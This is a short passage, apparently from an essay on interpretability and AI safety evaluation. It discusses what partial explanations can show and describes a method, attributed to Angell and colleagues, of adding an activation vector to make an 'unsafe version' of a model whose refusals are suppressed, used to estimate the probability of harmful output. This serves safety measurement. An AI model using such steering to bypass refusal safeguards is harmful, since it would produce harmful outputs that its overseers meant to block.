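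Part of this disagreement depends on whether the claim is that a dangerous mechanism is present or that it is absent. A partial explanation can be enough to show that a model contains such a mechanism, because whatever else the model contains, the mechanism is still there. Showing that a model has no such mechanism requires a limit on what the unexamined part could do, and nobody has a reliable one for large language models.

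A partial explanation can also be enough when a later step corrects for what it leaves out. Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of a model by adding a vector to its activations. The vector need not capture everything that determines whether the model refuses. As long as the unsafe version can produce every answer that the original can, the weights in the formula make the estimated probability of harm correct on average. An incomplete vector makes the estimate noisier, and the added noise can be measured by comparing the estimate with brute-force sampling on requests where harm is fairly common.
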